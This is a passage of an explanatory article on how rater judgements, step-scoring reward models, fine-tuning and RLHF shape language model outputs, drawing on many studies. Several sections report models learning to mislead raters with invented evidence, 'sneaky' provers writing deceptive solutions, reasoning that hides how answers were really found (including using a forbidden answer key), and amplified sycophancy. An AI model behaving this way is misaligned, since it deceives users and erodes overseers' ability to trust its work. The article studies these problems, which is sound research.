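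Few projects could afford 800,000 human labels, especially in subjects where only an expert can tell whether a step is right. *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on math problems that include images, describes the usual replacement, Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the correct final answer becomes that step's score. If 15 of 16 continuations from line 1 of the faulty shirt solution reached $68, line 1 would score 0.94. If only 3 of 16 continuations from line 2 did, line 2 would score 0.19.

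This method needs no raters, but it measures something slightly different from validity. If a capable model corrects the error in line 2 in most continuations, line 2 will get a high score despite being wrong.

Developers also have language models label the steps. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring to subjects beyond mathematics, sorts steps into good, OK and bad. A good step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and a sensible approach to the problem. A correct step is rated OK rather than good if it repeats earlier information or offers encouragement such as "Good job!", and bad if checking it would take extensive effort. These criteria closely resemble the ones OpenAI gave its raters.

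*PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents and reason about them before answering. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labeled the steps. The research team checked 50 complete runs by hand using the same criteria and agreed with 84 percent of the labels. Agreement with a frontier model varied by the kind of step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning.

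A kappa of 0.12 means agreement was barely better than chance. For reasoning steps, the labeller had to decide whether the text added "new useful information", which the researchers consider inherently subjective. A rater makes much the same judgement when deciding whether a sentence in an answer is padding. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the figure is imprecise. Still, using models instead of people doesn't seem to have made this judgement any easier.

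Other projects avoid the judgement. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic solutions in which every step lists the facts it relies on, the rule it applies and the conclusion. Each step is labelled according to whether it is valid given the steps before it. The resulting reward model ranks eight candidate solutions. It scores each one by its weakest step instead of multiplying the step scores, so solutions are not automatically penalised for having more steps.

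*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against using a reward model to score steps at all, because training can exploit its mistakes, as it can with any reward model. The paper proposes having a program check each step against a formal specification instead. That suits computer programs, whose operations have defined inputs and outputs, but it isn't much use for deciding whether a pupil will understand "80 × 0.85".

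### Solutions that are easy to check

Even a valid and complete solution can be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this with grade-school problems and GPT-4-family models. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

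In a study summarised in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 raters judged whether whole solutions, not just final answers, were valid. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly twice as many errors on a heavily trained model's solutions as on those of a less optimised model, and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy dropped most on problems that the heavily trained model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to check.

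Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other to make solutions easier to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. It earned reward when the verifier accepted its solution, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers added the deceptive solutions to the verifier's training data, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

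Over successive rounds, raters judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before any of this training, and more of them were correct. But the model's accuracy had risen only half as much as it did under training for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original result at about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct.

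The small verifier worked as a stand-in for a hurried human only if it was reasonably capable. With a verifier pretrained with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover wrote text that resembled an explanation but had almost no content. It produced long passages about defining "useful concepts" and gave a father's age in dollars.

An answer can be easy to check without being short. In OpenAI's example, the original model works out the father's age in two sentences. After five rounds of training, the model announces each calculation before doing it, and starts by working out a child's age that the question already gives. A rater with 45 seconds might like that predictability. But the later answer is also more verbose by NVIDIA's definition, and a tie-break in favour of the shorter answer would count against it.

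Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. The solver learned only to reach correct answers. The translator then rewrote each solution so that a verifier could check it, but kept the same answer. Accuracy was 57.0 percent for the solver and 56.9 percent after translation, compared with only 22.3 percent for a single model trained roughly the way Kirchner's was.

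Those models were small and old, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They tested the solutions on a verifier, not on people. They observed that the translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured as training went on, so the wordiness in OpenAI's example isn't inevitable.

### Wrong answers that raters approve

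Kirchner's sneaky prover produced misleading solutions because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval could unintentionally have a similar effect.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. There wasn't enough human data on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They had noticed in a pilot that people checking programs typically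 wrote two or three simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as closely as one person's verdicts matched another's.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students ten minutes for each program. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after the reinforcement learning.

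| Task and reward | Raters' overall error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more often correct. In the first row, raters were then wrong more than half the time on a question with two options, which is worse than guessing at random.

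The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. A few gullible raters can't explain it either, since 71 to 90 percent of raters became less accurate, depending on the task and the reward. Raters spent about as much time on the outputs from after training as on those from before, and the students wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

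Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on running tests, but many incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone makes raters miss errors, but here the reasoning itself had become more persuasive.

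The readers had three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to depend heavily on the model's argument. With unlimited time, they would surely have caught more of the invented evidence. But the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* spent about two minutes on each comparison, so three minutes isn't unusually short for this kind of work.

The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect today. The programming result is also less direct than the others, because the reward only imitated human approval. But the same mechanism can also operate in stronger models if the reward sometimes favours a convincing wrong answer over a clumsy right one and raters can't check everything.

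Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model for correctness made its solutions harder to judge than before training. This is compatible with Wen's finding that rewarding correctness misled people less than rewarding approval did, because the two studies used different baselines. The same model might write solutions that are hard to read without making its mistakes look especially convincing.

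### Whether the steps describe what the model did

The reasoning a model writes may not be how it found the answer. A model that writes "15% of $80 is $12, so the new price is $80 − $12 = $68" could have multiplied 80 by 0.85, or recalled a similar problem from its training data, and then written the steps people usually write. The text would be the same in each case, so raters would give it the same rating.

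The order of the text sometimes shows this. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped produce it. In an example that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the model names its choice in the first sentence and then argues for it. Steps written before the answer can affect it, but they may not record everything that did. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning happens in the network's internal calculations, which the written steps don't necessarily represent.

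In Kim and Lee's 2026 experiment, one model, the solver, found the answer and another, the translator, wrote the explanation. The translator received the solver's solution and wrote a new one, which reached the same answer 99.8 percent of the time in a separate test. A rater who checked the new solution line by line could correctly call it valid, complete and easy to follow, and still not know whether the solver had reasoned well, guessed, or made two errors that cancelled out. During training, the translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it wrote persuasive solutions for wrong answers.

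Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can verify it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Legibility is enough for many purposes. For example, a pupil who can follow and check each line of a discount calculation has learned how to work one out, even if the model reached its answer another way.

A rating of the reasoning shown isn't enough to predict how the model will behave on another problem. Suppose a model finds the number 68 in an answer key it was not supposed to use, then writes out a valid one-line discount calculation that gives 68. A rater should mark the calculation as valid. But a developer who took the high rating as evidence that the model can calculate discounts would be mistaken, and might not find out until the model was given a problem without an answer key.

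Training a model's reasoning to please readers could make this harder to detect. Kirchner and colleagues suggest leaving the reasoning alone and having a second model rewrite it as a readable solution, partly because pressure on the reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Ratings of the readable solution would then help improve explanations for users, and developers would have to study the original reasoning separately.

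## What a model learns from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy whole demonstrations, so the model can learn habits that aren't in the guidelines as easily as habits the guidelines require.

### One token at a time

Suppose a rater answers the shirt question with the bare "$68". Software splits this demonstration into tokens, here "$", "68" and a marker that ends the answer. The model reads the prompt and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. The software notes the probability of "$", which the rater actually used. It then shows the model the prompt followed by "$" and notes the probability of "68", and so on to the end. With invented probabilities, the result might look like this:

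| What the model has read | Rater's next token | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | $ | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The prompt and "$" | 68 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| The prompt and "$68" | End marker | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 2.41:

> loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum covers only the answer's tokens. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on systems of several AI agents, does this with a mask that multiplies each answer token's term by 1 and each prompt token's by 0, so the model doesn't learn to write prompts.

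Training adjusts the model slightly to lower the loss, which makes the rater's tokens more probable. It repeats this over many demonstrations. In this example, two-thirds of the loss comes from the end marker. The model already gave the price a high probability, but it gave more probability to continuing than to stopping, so it mainly learns from this rater to stop.

The formula has no term for quality. If the rater had written "$65" by mistake, the same calculation would have made "65" more probable. An answer that a rater admired and one that barely passed review have the same kind of effect once they are in the dataset. The loss also doesn't reward good alternatives, so training still pushes a model that would have written the one-line answer towards "$68". Raters' judgement affects the model only through which answers they write, edit or keep.

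The formula also doesn't settle disagreements between raters. If they give only the answer for 30 percent of prompts like this one and show steps for the other 70 percent, the loss is lowest when the model does both in the same proportions. The model may then answer the same question with just a number one time and with six steps another time. If the raters' choices depend on a clue in the prompt, such as a mention of homework, the model can learn to use that clue too.

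### How long answers outweigh short ones

Developers train on many demonstrations at once, so they have to average the losses. If 100 answers have 5 tokens each and another 100 have 200 tokens each, the short answers contain 500 tokens in total and the long ones 20,000. If the developer averages the per-token losses over all 20,500 tokens, about 98 percent of those losses come from the long answers, though they are only half of the demonstrations.

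The developer can instead average the loss within each answer first and then across answers. Short and long answers then have equal weight, but each token in a short answer counts 40 times as much as a token in a long one.

The per-answer average can bias a model toward short answers, even when the token average would reproduce the raters' mix of lengths. Suppose all 200 answers reply to the same prompt, and the first token shows whether the answer will be short or long. Under the token average, all 200 first tokens count equally, so the loss is lowest when the model starts a short answer half the time, as the raters did. Under the per-answer average, the first token of a short answer counts 40 times as much as that of a long one, so the loss is lowest when the model starts a short answer 40 times out of 41.

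That calculation assumes the model can fit the data exactly. Real models use the same parameters for every answer and usually stop training long before a perfect fit, so the 98 percent still matters, and most of the adjustment goes into making long answers more probable. *What Broke & Why* describes the choice of average as a hidden length bias, and warns that the common default favours long answers whether or not they are right.

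Developers differ in how much weight they give long outputs when computing the loss. *Tulu 3* (2024) summed the loss over tokens so that every token counted equally, and reports that this generally gave better results in early tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes two stages of supervised fine-tuning. The first stage averaged the loss over all tokens, and the second averaged it per conversation to reduce the dominance of long outputs.

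Some developers change the weighting by accident. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common software bug that averages the loss within each small batch and then averages those averages. If each small batch holds a single answer, the bug turns a token average into a per-answer average. Two teams training on the same demonstrations could therefore give short answers quite different amounts of influence.

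### Choosing demonstrations by quality or length

In 2023 and 2024, several groups tested which demonstrations are worth keeping. Their models are now old, but the experiments still shape much of the discussion.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers rated the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of those with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations written by an OpenAI model.

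To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made no difference to the grade, but filtering them raised it by about half a point.

The filter behind that half-point gain kept answers that forum users had voted for, but it also dropped answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, those written in the first person and those that referred to other people's answers. The gain could therefore come from better content, a more suitable length, a more assistant-like tone or all of these.

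Zhou and colleagues also wrote their own answers in a uniform style, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They report that this consistency generally improved the model in preliminary experiments but give no figures. LIMA seems to have learned the habit. When a parent asked for help because their clever daughter found other children boring, it began, "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" A rater on Project Lily today might well mark down that opening.

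*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used a much cruder filter, keeping only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on these answers won 46.3 percent of comparisons with one trained on LIMA's data and lost 28.3 percent. Most of the 1,000 answers would have failed the quality filter for AlpaGasus, another selection from the same data, which required a score of at least 4.5 out of 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically gave them 3.5.

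Zhao and colleagues ran two tests of whether their model won only because GPT-4 prefers long answers. In the first, they prevented rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and their model still won. This test is weak because a model that has finished answering and can't stop will probably produce padding. In the second, a fairer comparison, they prompted the models to write answers of similar length, and theirs won again.

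Human raters agreed with GPT-4, preferring the model trained on the longest answers to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71 percent of 425 judgements. The researchers had told the raters to disregard length, but as the lawyers in *JUDGMENTBENCH* showed, it is hard to know how well people can do that.

The most informative result came from rewriting the 1,000 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised each one, then improved its detail and structure while keeping its content. The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers instead of the originals raised the win rate from 3.16 to 6.00 percent, although the model's answers became slightly shorter. So length was a rough way of finding useful demonstrations, and much of the remaining gain came from how the answers presented their material. However,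 the language model used as the judge may itself favour bullet points.

Filtering for length also removes examples of when to be brief. A one-line answer would rarely be among the longest 1,000 out of 52,000, so the model would get little practice at stopping after "$68". Zhao and colleagues report that their models remained effective at summarising, where people prefer concise answers. But a request for a summary, unlike the shirt question, makes it explicit that the answer should be brief.

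### Copying ChatGPT's style

After ChatGPT's release, many groups fine-tuned smaller models on its answers, hoping to acquire its abilities cheaply. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much these models gained in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's and judged around 70 percent of them to be at least as good.

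The researchers then measured how closely the model's style matched ChatGPT's. For comparison, they measured how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched each other.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
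| Correlation of length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

By these measures, the model resembled ChatGPT almost as closely as ChatGPT resembled itself. The length correlation means that the model had learned roughly which prompts ChatGPT answers at length, as well as how to write long answers.

Fine-tuning did not improve the 13-billion-parameter model's knowledge. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15, compared with ChatGPT's 31. One of its answers, about two machine-learning algorithms, had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. The crowd workers had apparently rewarded the confident, orderly form, which fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters miss more errors in answers that sound authoritative.

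When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, it scored 27. Demonstrations can apparently raise accuracy on the kind of task they cover. Some of the difference may be due to the format of the answers, though. The test counts only exact matches, so a correct name inside a chatty sentence might score nothing, and the answers in these demonstrations were just a few words long.

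Gudibande and colleagues also warn against demonstrations that contain facts the model hasn't learned. Training makes the rater's answer more probable whether or not the model has any basis for it, so even an accurate demonstration may teach the model to guess in a confident tone.

### The claim that fine-tuning teaches form

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

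Several kinds of evidence suggest that demonstrations mostly teach a model style. A thousand demonstrations can turn a base model into a passable assistant, and a carefully written prompt can sometimes do so with no training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic tokens and had little effect on the meaning of the text. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports a failed attempt to teach small models good habits such as self-correction. Fine-tuning changed the models' opening phrases and hedges but not the abilities behind them, which the paper attributes to surface patterns being the easiest way to lower the loss. A stock opening can recur in every demonstration, while a particular fact may appear only once.

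The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge", "abilities" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity. They ask how much information someone must add to a pretrained model to reach a given score:

> complexity of a task = length of the shortest program that reaches the target score, given the model

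The program includes any demonstrations, prompts or model changes it needs. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once the pretrained model is available.

On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues also used, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. That is roughly as much information as a short paragraph, too little to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems and needed only to apply that ability.

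### Evidence that fine-tuning also teaches ability

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that earlier tests mostly measured conversational style. They fine-tuned one Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions, then tested both models on new GSM8K problems.

| Trained on | Correct answers | Comparisons won, with GPT-4o as judge |
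|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA demonstrations | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 GSM8K solutions | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the chattier model, although that model was right less than a third as often as the other. Evaluating fine-tuned models by preference alone can therefore mislead. The result also shows that a general assistant style doesn't bring out everything a model can learn to do.

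Raghavendra and colleagues then classified the mistakes of models trained on 100, 1,000 and all the examples. Formatting improved mostly with the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as more were added. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a few examples shouldn't be expected to bring out a model's best performance, since reaching a very high score may take a lot of information even when reaching a decent one takes little. This amendment makes the two sets of results compatible, but it also makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because the new version doesn't specify how short a program has to be or how high the score. Their own figures are also consistent with the critics' view. For one small model, the best GSM8K score they could reach was 58.4 percent when they started from the pretrained version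 and 82.8 percent from the fully trained one, although that training had included GSM8K problems.

### Lessons from long reasoning

Demonstrations from reasoning models are a harder test of the idea that fine-tuning changes only a model's style, because they include the working, with its mistakes and fresh starts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter chat model on 17,000 such demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent, a gain that is difficult to describe as a change of style.

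Yet much of the demonstrations' content turned out not to matter. Li and colleagues took about 4,600 demonstrations from another reasoning model, damaged them in various ways and retrained the chat model on each version. For the "wrong final answers" version, they instead used a similar number of failed solutions.

| Demonstrations | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 56.7% |
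| Intact | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |

The model lost little when it was trained on demonstrations in which most of the numbers were nonsense, but it gained nothing from demonstrations with the steps in the wrong order. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than content. However, performance collapsed when every digit was random, which suggests that content matters to some extent. The small differences are uncertain because two of the benchmarks contain only a few dozen problems each.

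In the last row, the working was deleted from the demonstrations, leaving the full step-by-step explanation that raters usually judge. Training on these demonstrations made the model worse than it had been at the start. A clean solution shows how to reach the answer but not what to do after a mistake, which seems to have been the useful part for the model.

Li and colleagues also saw a model imitate the style of reasoning without becoming more accurate. After they trained it on demonstrations with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy was 53.5 percent, lower than before the training. A rater who skimmed its output might easily have thought it reasoned better than the original.

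These results suggest that form and ability overlap. The order in which a model tries, checks and abandons ideas is a kind of form, but unlike a heading or a friendly opening, it affects whether the answer is right. Wording shows a similar overlap. The distilled model in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did.

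### Newer work on what transfers

Researchers in 2026 have moved from asking whether fine-tuning teaches ability to asking when it does. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports findings on both sides. In one study, training on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, which suggests that the model mostly learned a format. In others, fine-tuning on varied prompts generalized to new problems better than reinforcement learning did.

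The strength of the original model seems to explain some of the conflict. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that stronger models learned procedures such as backtracking even from demonstrations of a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones imitated "surface verbosity". A long demonstration could therefore teach a weaker model only to write more. Performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and then recovered during training, so a researcher who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the model had only memorised its examples. The paper also reports that safety declined as reasoning improved.

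The choice and number of demonstrations matter too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had a matching budget of attempts, and better with a careful mixture of sources. Many researchers believe that fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, but the paper argues that the usual comparison is unequal, because reinforcement learning generates a very large number of attempts and fine-tuning often gets far fewer examples. Larger datasets included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which seemed to help the model with new problems. If that holds more widely, a guideline that makes every rater solve problems in the same approved way could produce tidy answers and a less adaptable model.

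Other developers use demonstrations to teach form and reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that demonstrations of form alone were enough to teach a model the required layout, and that its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. The model had only one billion parameters. The paper predicts that larger models would need even fewer demonstrations, but doesn't show this.

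Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the price of an $80 shirt, since any current model can work out 15 percent. Demonstrations can still change how the model presents the answer, and in Raghavendra's experiments, 100 examples were enough to teach most of a format. A hundred answers from a new group of raters that all begin with "Great question!" could therefore teach the model to begin that way too, so the developer should check for such patterns before training starts.

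## What a model learns from ratings and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning, at its best, reproduces raters' habits at the rate they occur. Training on comparisons can greatly exaggerate them. If raters choose the six-step answer about the shirt over the one-line answer 60 percent of the time, reinforcement learning can produce a model that writes six steps 98 percent of the time, even if every part of the system works as intended.

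### How choices become rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry rule. LMArena uses it to rank chatbots, and here it applies to two answers to the same prompt:

> P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The reward model gives the two answers rewards r_A and r_B, and σ turns the gap between them into the probability that raters choose A, as it does with chatbot strengths. If r_A is higher by 1, raters are predicted to choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 percent. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0.

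Training adjusts the rewards to fit the choices that raters made. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the standard loss for one comparison:

> loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is small if the reward model puts the chosen answer well ahead and large if it puts the rejected one ahead. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers 100 times and choose the longer one 60 times. The average loss then depends on the reward gap:

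| Reward gap in favour of the longer answer | Predicted share of choices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.673 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.713 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction matches the raters' choices, at a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. A larger gap would reduce the loss on the 60 comparisons where raters chose the longer answer, but it would increase the loss on the other 40 by more. So far, the reward model's scores accurately reflect the raters' mild preference.

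Developers who have scores instead of comparisons can train the reward model to predict them. With a squared-error loss, the model learns the average score, so an answer that half the raters give a 3 and half give a 4 gets a reward of 3.5. With either kind of label, the model reduces disagreement between raters to a single number. A reward gap of 0.405 between two answers could mean that 60 percent of raters firmly want the longer one, or that all of them are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards it.

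### How a small reward becomes a habit

With its penalty for leaving the starting model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, reinforcement learning tries to maximise

> average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two models' probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the price of each unit of difference. The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

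> new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r ÷ β)

For two answers, this means that

> new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

With a reward gap of ln(1.5), training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. The following results assume that the starting model writes both answers equally often.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Final share of longer answers |
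|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

At β = 1 the model writes the longer answer as often as raters prefer it, and at β = 0.1 it almost always writes the longer answer. Moving from an even split to 98 percent longer answers raises the average reward by only about 0.20. The KL divergence of that move is about 0.61, and the penalty is β times the divergence. The penalty is therefore about 0.06 at β = 0.1, well below the added reward, but about 0.61 at β = 1, well above it.

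β is usually set between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper derives the same result in a slightly different form. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, that answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β). With β = 0.1 and two answers that start equally likely, an 80 to 20 preference gives the preferred answer a final probability of 99.9999 percent. The result also holds for direct preference optimization.

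Without any penalty, the model that earns the most reward always gives the answer that most raters prefer, however small the majority. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two answers that raters prefer 51 to 49. They stress that the model would always give the first one even if the reward model represented the raters perfectly.

Scores have a similar effect. In HelpSteer2, answers with 1,000 extra characters scored a tenth of a point higher on average. If a reward model learned that difference, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e, or about 2.7. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the longer one's probability would rise from 50 to 73 percent.

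Instead of using reinforcement learning, some developers have the model write several answers to each prompt and show users the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model writes four answers, each equally likely to be short or long, and every long answer gets a slightly higher reward than every short one. The selected answer is short only if all four are short, which happens one time in 16, so users see a long answer 94 percent of the time. The size of the reward advantage doesn't matter with this method, so an advantage of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.405.

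### What the calculation assumes

The 98 percent figure holds only if the starting model is equally likely to write the longer or the shorter answer. Training with β = 0.1 raises a 10 percent chance of writing the longer answer to 86.5 percent, and a 1 percent chance to 37 percent. The demonstrations used to train the starting model therefore still affect the result. At β = 1, the trained model likewise matches the raters only if it starts from even odds. Xiao and colleagues object to the usual penalty partly because it passes on the starting model's preferences.

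The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the 60 percent exactly and that reinforcement learning has reached the best solution. Real training uses a limited number of comparisons and often stops early. According to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI seems to use early stopping as one of its methods. Stopping early can reduce the effect but not remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same solution.

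β also means little without the scale of the rewards. Some developers divide the rewards by their standard deviation before training. If that doubles every gap between rewards, it has the same effect on the solution as halving β. The same setting of β = 0.1 may therefore have quite different effects at two companies.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that raters disagree about the same prompt. Suppose instead that 90 percent of raters prefer the longer answer on half of all prompts, where the user is plainly a student, and only 30 percent do on the other half. The average is still 60 percent. But if the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, training with β = 0.1 produces long answers for nearly all the students and short ones for nearly everyone else. Only half the answers are then long, and most users get the length that most raters preferred for their kind of prompt.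 A question about the price of an $80 shirt contains no such clue, so the model has to favor the same length for everyone.

The formula treats the labels as preferences, although they may also reflect other things. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers what happens if working conditions systematically shift raters' state of mind. If tired raters tended to choose the answer with more headings, for example, the reward model would learn that tendency too. The paper also cites earlier research in which image classifiers linked activities with gender more strongly than their training data did, so amplification isn't limited to language models.

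### When amplification is useful

Developers often want amplification. If 60 percent of raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one and the other 40 percent miss the mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98 percent of the time is better than one that gives it 60 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues compare this to a majority vote and note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's early data to random noise.

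The formula does not distinguish raters' errors from their tastes. A developer who lowers β to remove the influence of the 40 percent of raters who overlooked a mistake also removes the influence of the 40 percent who had a good reason to want a shorter answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a behaviour more common. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any feature of an answer, including its length. Training increases a feature if the starting model's answers that have it tend to earn more reward than those that don't, with extra weight on the highest rewards. The change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never produces the feature, because training then has little variety to select from.

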